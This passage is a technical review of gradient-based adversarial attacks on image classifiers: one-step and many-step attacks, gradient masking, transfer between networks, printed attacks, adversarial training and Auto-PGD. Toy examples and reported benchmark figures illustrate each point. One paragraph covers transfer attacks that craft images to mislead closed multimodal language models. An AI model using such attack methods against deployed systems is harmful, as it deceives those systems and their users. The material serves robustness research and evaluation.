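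These results complicate the case for refinement. The attack with the random step uses no information from the failed one-step attack. It restarts from a random point and uses only one gradient. A single restart of this kind made the trained Inception v3 misclassify well over a third of all images, in addition to those that one plain step fooled. The twenty small steps in the 2016 experiment did far better, with an error rate of 98.5%. But Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat the random start twenty times on the same images, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining gap more random restarts would have closed.

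Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way had over 90% accuracy against the attack used in training but 18.0% against projected gradient descent with 20 steps. They proposed generating some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. This reduced the masking, but the resulting networks were about as vulnerable to white-box many-step attacks as before.

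In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network was trained on FGSM images. At around the 13th pass through the training data, its accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped, while its accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found an early sign of this collapse. Before it happened, a few of the attacked training images already had a lower loss than the originals, even though the attack was meant to raise it. One-step training thus still has the 2016 network's weakness, although the paper proposes preventing it by penalising these abnormal images.

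### How small steps recover from a bad start

A many-step attack starts with the same misleading gradient as a one-step attack but takes a much smaller step along it. With ε = 16 and steps of 1, the first gradient determines only a sixteenth of the largest permitted change. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the slightly changed image, where the curvature that made the first gradient misleading may already have less effect.

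Take the earlier two-pixel image, with the same limit of 8 and the same error threshold of 0.69, but suppose that the loss is now

J = 0.35 − 0.0075a + 0.02b + 0.005ab

At the original image, the gradient is −0.0075 for the first pixel and 0.02 for the second. FGSM therefore lowers the first pixel by 8 and raises the second by 8. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 0.35 to 0.57. Instead, the loss falls to 0.25, and the model's probability for the correct label rises from 70% to 78%.

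The error comes from the last term. The gradient for the first pixel is −0.0075 + 0.005b, so it is negative at the original image but becomes positive once b exceeds 1.5. The table shows an attack that changes each pixel by 1 per step.

| Step | Change to the two pixels (a, b) | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | −1, 1 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 2 | −2, 2 | 0.39 | 68% |
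| 4 | 0, 4 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 6 | 2, 6 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 8 | 4, 8 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 10 | 6, 8 | 0.71 | 49% |

The first two steps move the first pixel the wrong way. The third gradient reverses its direction, and the attack succeeds at step 10. An attacker can also refine the failed FGSM image, where a = −8 and b = 8. The gradient there increases the first pixel's value from the first step, but the value has to change by much more, and the attack takes 14 steps to reach the same successful image.

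Taking many small steps does not always overcome gradient masking. Recomputing the gradient at each step is not enough if masking affects the gradients all along the attack's path. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested attacks on classifiers of marks on voting papers, including a network called ResNet-20. It set ε = 255, which lets the attacker replace the image completely, so no image should have withstood the attack, but one many-step attack left 16% of the images correctly classified in one test. The paper attributes this to gradient masking and found the same problem with every many-step attack it ran on ResNet-20 using the standard loss.

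### More steps for trained networks

Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, found that their attack needed more steps to reach a high success rate on an adversarially trained network than on a normal one. They varied the number of steps on three networks and reported the results in a graph, without giving numbers in the text. Their competition entry placed fifth in a contest for making classifiers give a label chosen by the attacker. It built each image by attacking six networks jointly, including the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 experiments.

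*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest held the year before, contains the same observation from another team in almost the same words and with nearly the same attack formula, so it is safer to treat the two as one finding. Separately, the entrant Sangxia Huang reports in it that his attacks typically fooled undefended networks in three or four rounds but needed more on adversarially trained ones. Huang's final attack, which targeted an undefended Inception v3, an adversarially trained version and five other networks jointly, succeeded at ε = 16 on 96.7% of images against the undefended Inception v3 and 83.7% against the trained version.

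The trained networks may have had fewer adversarial examples within the limit, making them harder to find, or they may have had about as many, but misleading gradients made the attack's first steps ineffective, as in the two-pixel example. The 2016 results fit the second explanation better for larger limits, since the trained and undefended networks had almost the same accuracy once the attack had twenty steps. In either case, testing both kinds of network with the same small number of steps would make the trained one look more robust than it is.

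### What became of the one-step test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, advises never using FGSM as the only attack. It notes that FGSM was a demonstration that networks are close to linear, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly. It also warns against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, which is how the 73.9% result was obtained.

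The guide recommends several checks that would have exposed the problem. Many-step attacks should succeed more often than one-step attacks, and success should rise with ε. On the trained network, the one-step attack became slightly less successful as ε rose from 2 to 8. The guide also recommends adding steps until doubling their number no longer helps. *MemLoss* (2025) applied a check of this kind to a network trained on small colour photographs. Accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps and 52.10% after 1,000, a drop of only 0.13 percentage points.

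Many-step attacks are now the usual test of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describes projected gradient descent as a standard evaluation tool and says that FGSM underestimates a model's weaknesses. Many researchers also use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that one of the four needs no gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to inflate the measured robustness. Stricter tests were justified, since Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

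*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test because it takes little compute, though the test is only one part of a broader security score.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used the one-step attack only to check for masking, not to measure robustness. He trained six versions of the language model GPT-2 Small to resist changes to the numbers that represent its words. He then compared each version's loss after one attack step with its loss after ten, and accepted the version only if the two differed by at most 0.10. Four of the six passed, and he ranked those four by how much the ten-step attack raised their loss.

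The undefended model had the largest difference, 0.907, although nothing in its training had encouraged masking. A large difference may therefore reflect a curved loss rather than masking. A small difference does not rule out masking, which can defeat both attacks, as it did on the ballot classifier.

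## Attacks built on one model and used on another, or printed on paper

In the experiments so far, the attacker computed almost every gradient on the network under attack, the target. An attacker without access to the target can compute the gradients on another network, the source, and send the finished image to the target. Refinement then raises the loss on the source, but the attacker cannot see how it changes the loss on the target. Printing an image and photographing it creates a similar problem, because the network never receives the exact pixels that the attacker refined. In both cases, extra steps can lower the success rate.

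### Refining against the wrong network

Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, attribute transfer to a large region of adversarial inputs that different models share. Dong and colleagues add that a network can have exceptional regions around an image, where it errs but other networks do not. A many-step attack follows the source model's gradient at each step, so it can easily end in one of these regions. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

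The first two-pixel example can show the effect. The limit is again 8, and a network misclassifies the image once its loss exceeds 0.693 (rounded to 0.69 earlier). The old loss, 0.30 + 0.05a + 0.05b − 0.01b², is now the source's loss. Suppose the target's loss is 0.30 + 0.03a + 0.03b, with no squared term. The attacker takes one full FGSM step, sees it fail on the source, and refines the image.

| Refining steps after FGSM | Change to the two pixels (a, b) | Loss on the source | Loss on the target |
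|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 8 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 8, 7 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8, 6 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 8, 5 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The image that failed against the source model already fooled the target. The third refining step fools the source, but it also lowers the target's loss to 0.690, just low enough for the target to predict the correct label. Taking small steps from the original image doesn't fool the target either, because the target's loss never rises above 0.63.

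### Transfer between four Inception networks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues also measured transfer between the four undefended networks of their 1,000-image test. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, one was Inception v3 with a different activation function (the function each unit applies to its input), and one was Inception v4. For each pair, they built the attacked images on one network (the source) and ran them through both that network and a second one (the target). The transfer rate is the share of images that the target misclassified, among those that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last two columns of the table are averages over the twelve source-target pairs.

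| Attack at ε = 16 | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 39% | 46% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 99–100% | 12% | 31% |

Attacks that worked better on the source model transferred worse to other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that many-step attacks overfit to the source model's weights, but did not investigate further.

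The transfer rate makes BIM look worse than it is, because the rate excludes images that didn't fool the source model. FGSM failed on more images, so the ones it succeeded on were probably easier on average, and other networks would also tend to get them wrong. When all 1,000 images count, BIM's disadvantage shrinks from 15 points to about 5. It nearly disappears between the two ordinary copies of Inception v3, where the error rate is 52% in both directions for FGSM, and 51% in one direction and 50% in the other for BIM.

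The attack on the least likely class does transfer poorly. It almost never failed on its source model, but the average error rate on other models was only 31%, and Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of images without any attack. However, this attack differs from FGSM in its direction as well as its number of steps, and either difference could explain the poor transfer.

A larger perturbation limit helps attacks transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the limit, ε, from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%. An attacker who can't see the target model therefore has a reason to keep enlarging the perturbation after the image already fools the source model.

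### Printing and photographing the images

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues built every adversarial image using the same Inception v3 model that later classified the photographs. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5x phone. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They used normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, but deliberately did not control the lighting, angle or distance carefully.

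They measured the damage with the destruction rate:

d = (images classified correctly when clean, wrongly after the attack, and correctly again after the photograph) / (images classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack)

A destruction rate of 40% means that four in ten successful adversarial examples stopped working. Each test used 102 images, either chosen at random or selected by the attacker. The attacker selected only images that the network classified correctly when clean. After the attack, the network also had to give a wrong label at least 80% probability and leave the correct one out of its top five. The accuracy figures below are for the random images.

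| Attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but on photographs of the printed images it lowered accuracy by only 11 points compared with clean images, while FGSM lowered it by 43. The samples are small and each attack was tested on its own random set of images, but the differences are too large for that to explain the reversal.

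Selecting the most convincing adversarial images made FGSM more reliable but made both many-step attacks less reliable, which Kurakin and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that many-step attacks often reach very high confidence through small pixel changes that depend on one another, and that photographing the image disrupts how those changes work together.

The size of the changes also matters. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 16. In a many-step attack, a pixel that goes up in eleven steps of 1 and down in nine ends up only 2 from its original value. If printing and photographing shift a pixel by 5, a change of 16 survives, but a change of 2 may be reversed. FGSM's results support this. Its destruction rate on random images rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2, where BIM's was 71.7%, so FGSM loses most of its advantage when it also has to make small changes.

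Kurakin and colleagues also tried simpler distortions on 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the many-step examples. A brightness change shifts all pixels together and mostly preserves the differences between them. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and noise changes each one separately, so they damage fine patterns most.

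### Momentum

Dong and colleagues proposed a remedy for poor transfer that keeps the many steps. Their attack adds up the gradients from all steps so far and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The running total g starts at zero. The attack divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because gradients vary greatly in size from step to step and a large one would otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 this is the plain iterative attack, and with μ = 1, which transferred best, every earlier gradient keeps its full weight. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps T, as in the plain attack.

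On the two-pixel source, the gradient for the second pixel turns negative once b reaches 3, and the plain attack reverses at once. With μ = 1, the first three steps have added 0.50, 0.38 and 0.17 to that pixel's total, so the total stays positive after a fourth contribution of −0.17. The pixel keeps rising to 5 before it turns back. The target still makes no error in this small example, but the source's curvature now takes longer to divert the attack.

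The improvement on real networks was large. The table gives average success rates on networks other than the source, over the twelve pairs of undefended networks in each of two studies, the one by Dong and colleagues and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Each study used 1,000 images that all its networks classified correctly, and counted every image, whether or not the attack had fooled the source.

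| Attack at ε = 16 | Dong and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 33.4% |
| Ten steps | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Ten steps from a random start (PGD) | – | 21.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Ten steps with Adam | – | 61.7% |

Adam, a method for training networks, also tracks the squared gradients. Yin and colleagues adapted it to speed up changes to pixels with small gradients, and made the steps shrink over time.

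Plain iteration therefore transfers less well than a single step even when failures on the source model are counted, but the gap averages only 3 to 4 points and does not appear in every test. In Dong and colleagues' tests, ten plain steps did worse than FGSM on ten of the twelve pairs and better on two. Adding momentum roughly doubled the success rate with the same ten gradients and the same ε. Against adversarially trained networks, no attack built on a single source model succeeded more than 31.3% of the time in either study.

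Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They think this helps the attack escape regions where only the source model misclassifies the image. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that pixels which keep moving the same way end up further from their original values, so the total change is larger even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In that case, part of momentum's advantage would come from using more of the permitted change.

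The most direct evidence for overfitting comes from attacks on several source models at once. Dong and colleagues combined the raw class scores of three networks and tested the resulting images on a fourth. Ten steps without momentum beat FGSM on all four held-out networks, with success rates of 43.5–72.1% compared with 35.9–45.7%, and adding momentum raised the rates to 69.6–87.9%. Refinement helps again when an image has to raise the loss of several networks, just as a larger training set makes a model less likely to learn quirks of the data.

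### The number of steps

Dong and colleagues built attacks on Inception v3 using 1 to 10 steps. As the number of steps increased, plain iteration gradually became less successful on other networks, while iteration with momentum kept a high success rate. Yin and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps and found that success on Inception v4 fell for plain iteration, momentum and Adam.

With a step size of ε/T, a single step of plain iteration or momentum is the same as FGSM, which transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 on 32.1% of images. Ten plain steps lowered this to 27.5%, a loss of about one success in seven, while raising success on the source from 72.2% to 100%. Ten steps with momentum raised the transfer rate to 54.3%. Momentum's transfer rate must therefore rise steeply before it falls, so the decline Yin and colleagues describe can only apply to the later part of its curve.

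### Current transfer attacks

Plain iteration still transfers less well than single-step FGSM. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over one hundred transfer attacks, mostly with ResNet-50 as the source, and used ε = 16 and ten steps for attacks that accept any wrong label. On seven other networks without special defences, FGSM caused errors on an average of 28.5% of images and plain iteration on 19.6%. Plain iteration did worse on all seven, including four vision transformers, a type of network that did not exist at the time of the 2016 tests.

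Newer attacks with the same ten steps succeed far more often. Momentum averaged a 34.3% success rate on these networks, while the best of the other gradient methods averaged 86.7%. That method searches for images around which the source model's loss stays high when the pixels change slightly, because such images are more likely to fool a somewhat different network too. Another method, which computes gradients on randomly transformed inputs, reached 96.5%. Such attacks often compute many gradients per step, and *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, notes that they can take orders of magnitude more computation than simple attacks. The extra computation runs on the attacker's own source model, so it uses none of the query budget.

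With methods like these, more steps often help. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) varied the number of steps for seven attacks. All except plain iteration improved at first as steps were added, and one that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby images kept improving throughout. The difference between plain iteration and the other methods is clearest for attacks that require one particular wrong label. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) used between 10 and 400 steps to transfer such attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. Plain iteration's success rate never exceeded 0.2%, while the rate for a method that blends in parts of other images and looks for regions of steadily high loss rose from 0.6% at 10 steps to 14.6% at 100 and 17.1% at 400.

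*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) warns that too many steps can harm transfer with existing methods. Its own attack benefits from more steps because they add more varied source models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images built on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those built on ordinary ones.

Attackers can also use transfer against commercial systems that accept both images and text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use several open models to build images meant to make a closed model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They compute gradients on copies of the image with altered brightness and colour balance, which is meant to make the changes depend less on the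 quirks of any one source model. They report that their attack outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. *SoK* points out that an attacker cannot know the best number of steps before the attack or infer it from the loss on the source model, so the number remains a guess.

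## Classifiers trained against many-step attacks

The networks in the 2016 experiments learned to resist one gradient step but still failed against twenty small ones. An obvious remedy is to train on images from a many-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did this with handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Their networks kept much of their accuracy under attacks with more steps than the attacks used in training. Against such networks, extra steps soon gain the attacker very little, and the attacker may do better by starting from a different point or changing how the attack chooses each step.

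### Training on the worst image the attacker can find

Mądry and colleagues described training as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: average over images of ( maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε. In the inner problem, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average, which is why people call the method min-max training.

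The formula sets a goal that does not depend on any particular attack. If the largest loss within the limit is below 0.69 for an image, the correct label always keeps a probability above 50%, so no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

Nobody can compute that largest loss exactly for a big network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within ε of the original image and takes the same small, clipped steps as BIM.

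During training, they ran PGD on every image, replaced the image with the result, and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on it. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst image can be used to reduce the worst loss, even though a different change may become the worst one as soon as the weights move. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

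For the digits, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the photographs, it took 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The networks also had to be large enough. Small ones trained on PGD images gave every input the same label, although they could learn to classify clean images when trained on those instead.

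The table shows how the digit network performed under longer attacks and more random starts. An attack with several starts succeeds on an image if any of its runs succeeds.

| Attack on the trained digit network | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
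| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. It was much less resistant to many-step attacks than the digit network, but its accuracy did not collapse as that of the network trained on one-step attacks had.

Longer runs and more starts each helped a little against the digit network. One 40-step run succeeded on 5.7% of the digits that the network classified correctly without an attack. Twenty independent runs together succeeded on about 8.5%, but would have succeeded on 69% if every digit had been equally vulnerable. The digits must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, with most almost immune to this attack from any starting point.

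### Different starts, similar losses

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five digits and five photographs, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

The runs ended at different attacked images, which were about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the limit. The loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. PGD was finding many separate loss peaks of similar height.

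From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that PGD rarely reaches.

Later tests on their CIFAR-10 network mostly support the conjecture. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran several kinds of PGD on a publicly available copy, with 100 steps from each of five starts. The most successful kind reduced its accuracy to 44.81%. AutoAttack, their set of four different attacks, reduced it only slightly further, to 44.04%. On the digit network, a random search attack that doesn't use gradients reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best plain PGD reduced it only to 90.29%. PGD had therefore missed some adversarial examples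 within the limit, though this doesn't contradict a conjecture about gradient attacks.

Some starts can also be more useful than others even when their final losses are similar. Suppose different runs on one image end with losses between 0.66 and 0.70. With two possible labels, only the runs that end above 0.69 succeed. An attacker may therefore need many starts when most runs end just below that threshold.

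### A thousand restarts

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika improved on Mądry's CIFAR-10 result by using more data. They first trained a network on attacked versions of ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, and then briefly on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Under a 20-step attack at ε = 8, the network's accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's method alone.

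Lengthening the attack to 100 steps reduced accuracy only to 57.2%, or about 20 fewer correctly classified images in the test set of 10,000. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then attacked 1,000 of the test images with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts. Accuracy on those images was 52.9%.

The extra starts seem to have lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the extra steps. But the 57.2% was measured on the full test set and the 52.9% on only 1,000 images. If accuracy on the full set is 57.2%, accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 will fall between about 54% and 60% in 95% of cases. The 52.9% is outside this range, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. On the full set, the extra starts could still have lowered accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

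Running one 100-step attack on the same 1,000 images would have removed this uncertainty, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not report such a test. They also do not say how Mosbach chose the images or whether his attack used the same step size as theirs.

Croce and Hein later attacked this network on the full test set, again with 100 steps from each of five starts. The strongest variant of plain PGD left the network 57.13% accurate, so a few restarts gained almost nothing. A thousand restarts could still lower accuracy by several points if random starts very rarely succeed on some images. If one start in 1,000 works on an image, five starts have only a 0.5% chance of success, while 1,000 starts have a 63% chance.

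The comparison is also weak evidence about efficiency, because Mosbach's attack used up to 100,000 gradients per image and the single long run used 100. A fair comparison of restarts with refinement would require a single attack of 100,000 steps, though with a fixed step size most of those steps could easily be wasted.

### Walking in circles

PGD makes its only random choice at the start. After that, each image determines the next unless the network itself behaves randomly, so a fixed-step attack that returns to an earlier image is stuck in a cycle. Doldo and colleagues can therefore safely stop PGD as soon as an image recurs.

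Another two-pixel image shows how a cycle forms. The limit is 8, the step size is 2, and the attack needs a loss above 0.69. Suppose the loss is

J = 0.20 + 0.03a + 0.18b − 0.03b²

The gradient for the first pixel is always 0.03, so the attack keeps raising that pixel to its limit. The gradient for the second is 0.18 − 0.06b, which is positive when b < 3 and negative when b > 3.

| Step | Change to the two pixels (a, b) | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
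|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 0.56 | 57% |
| 3 | 6, 2 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 4 | 8, 4 | 0.68 | 51% |
| 5 | 8, 2 | 0.68 | 51% |
| 6 | 8, 4 | 0.68 | 51% |

Step 6 returns to the image from step 4, so the attack will alternate between the same two images forever. A successful image lies halfway between them, at a = 8 and b = 3, where the loss is 0.71 and the probability of the correct label is 49%. The attack keeps jumping over this point because its step is too long.

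A restart can solve the problem. If the attack starts from a = 1 and b = 1, the first step moves the second pixel to 3, where it stays because its gradient is zero. The first pixel then rises to its limit, and the attack succeeds at step 4. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0 would lead back to the old cycle. About half of the whole-number starting points work, so an attacker who restarts from random ones would probably succeed after a few tries, without learning anything from the failed run.

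Doldo and colleagues found cycles of this kind on real networks, always with the image at the edge of the permitted range. Many cycles had two images, as in the example, but some were longer, especially on small photographs. Cycles can take many steps to form. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack began alternating between two images after 845 steps.

### How many steps are worth taking

Doldo and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with a maximum change per pixel of ε = 4 and a step size of 1. Successful attacks took a median of three steps, so at least half of them ended before any pixel had changed by the full permitted amount.

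Some images reportedly need thousands of steps, which is why researchers set such high step limits. An attacker can't tell in advance which images these are, so an attack that doesn't check for cycles runs to the limit on every image where it never fools the network. Three popular software libraries waste even more steps because their PGD keeps running after it has fooled the network.

Doldo and colleagues measured how much computation PGD avoids by stopping when it enters a cycle, using twelve adversarially trained networks and a limit of 1,000 steps. They compared this version, which also stops when it succeeds, with one that stops early only when it succeeds, so both left exactly the same images correctly classified.

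| Image collection | Networks tested | Steps saved by stopping at a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42–92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46–96% |
| CIFAR-100, similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes | 4 | under 2% on two, about 96% on the others |

On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no savings, at least half of the failed attacks used all 1,000 steps without repeating an image. A lack of cycles therefore does not mean the attack is making useful progress.

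In Doldo and colleagues' results for the seven CIFAR networks, doubling the maximum number of steps from 500 to 1,000 left accuracy unchanged on four networks and lowered it by at most 0.09 percentage points on the other three. The two largest drops, 0.08 and 0.09 points, occurred on the networks where the attack rarely cycled. More steps may therefore help very slightly when the attack is still reaching new images.

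### Shorter steps from the best point so far

In the two-pixel example, the attacker could return to a = 8 and b = 4 instead of using a new start. With the step size halved to 1, the next step would move the second pixel to 3, and the attack would succeed. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD similarly keeps the best failed candidate and continues from it with smaller steps, which makes it the closest image counterpart to rerunning an attack on its best failure.

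Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each move also keeps some of the previous move's direction. If xₖ is the image after k steps and zₖ₊₁ is the image that an ordinary PGD step would produce next, Auto-PGD goes to

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

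- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

Whenever the attack halves its step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The second condition is meant to get the attack out of cycles. The attack searches widely at first and then concentrates around its best candidate. Because the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, a longer run spends longer on the wide search. Croce and Hein found that when the attack was allowed more steps, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, whereas plain PGD levelled off after a few steps at almost any step size.

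They compared the two attacks on 43 defended networks, running each for 100 steps from each of five starting points. They tested six versions of plain PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without the momentum that Auto-PGD uses. The version that most often did best lowered average accuracy to 54.84%, while Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00%. Auto-PGD beat all six versions on 32 of the 43 networks.

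The average gain of 0.84 percentage points is small, and five networks contributed about two-thirds of the total gain. The median gain over that same version of PGD, calculated from the results for each network, was only 0.25 points. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 44.81% to 44.56%, and on the network by Hendrycks and colleagues it fell from 57.14% to 57.00%.

The comparison is unusually fair because both attacks had the same limit, momentum, and number of gradients and restarts. The gain must therefore come from shrinking the steps and returning to the best image. Croce and Hein did not test these two changes separately, so we don't know how much returning to the best image helps on its own.

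Auto-PGD did worst on networks with masked gradients, where plain PGD with a fixed step of 2ε often did better. Croce and Hein liken steps that large to an informed random search. If the gradients around the best candidate are misleading, searching that area more carefully is a poor use of the remaining iterations.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. They report that it left accuracy 7 to 12 points higher than plain PGD did on four of their seven CIFAR networks. Croce and Hein also tested one of these four, and report the same accuracy on clean images, 89.69%. Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD on this network, but Croce and Hein got 61.47% with the same limit, number of steps and number of restarts. Their results for plain PGD are close, at 62.02% and 61.86%. Something probably went wrong in Doldo and colleagues' later Auto-PGD test,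 so it is weak evidence against the method.

### Changing what the attack climbs

Croce and Hein gained more by changing the loss than by changing the step rule. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. They therefore also tried a loss based on the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct label and for the highest-scoring wrong one. With this loss, the same version of plain PGD reduced average accuracy to 50.42%, compared with 54.84% with the usual loss. This 4.4-point improvement is about five times as large as the one from Auto-PGD's step rule.

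Their strongest single attack on most of the photograph networks combined Auto-PGD with another loss based on raw scores. It aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps for each. On the network by Hendrycks and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on the full test set to 54.94%, using at most 900 gradients per image. Mosbach got 52.9% with 100,000 gradients per image on 1,000 images, a difference small enough to be due to the choice of images. A few runs aimed at different labels might therefore have found most of what his thousand restarts found.

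Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, also found that searching more widely helps. Their attack combines each gradient with the previous search direction, which produces longer moves. It first checks whether to halve the step size after 43% of the steps, compared with 22% for Auto-PGD. When it halves the step size, it returns to the best image it has found, as Auto-PGD does.

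The new attack did better than Auto-PGD on more than 90% of 30 robust networks, typically by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Yamamura and colleagues attribute this to the attack exploring a wider variety of possible mistakes, because the network's most likely wrong label changes more often as the attack makes longer moves. The later checkpoints alone made little difference, at most 0.21 points on the five networks used to choose them, so most of the gain probably comes from the new search directions.

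### An attack that combined all the starting points

A contest at the 2025 ECML-PKDD machine-learning conference rewarded attackers for repeating an attack many times. The target was a neural network that uses 87 numbers per collision to distinguish two kinds of simulated particle collision. It classified all 5,000 examples correctly before the attack. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning entry.

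The contest did not set a perturbation limit. It used the score

S = F · e^(−20D)

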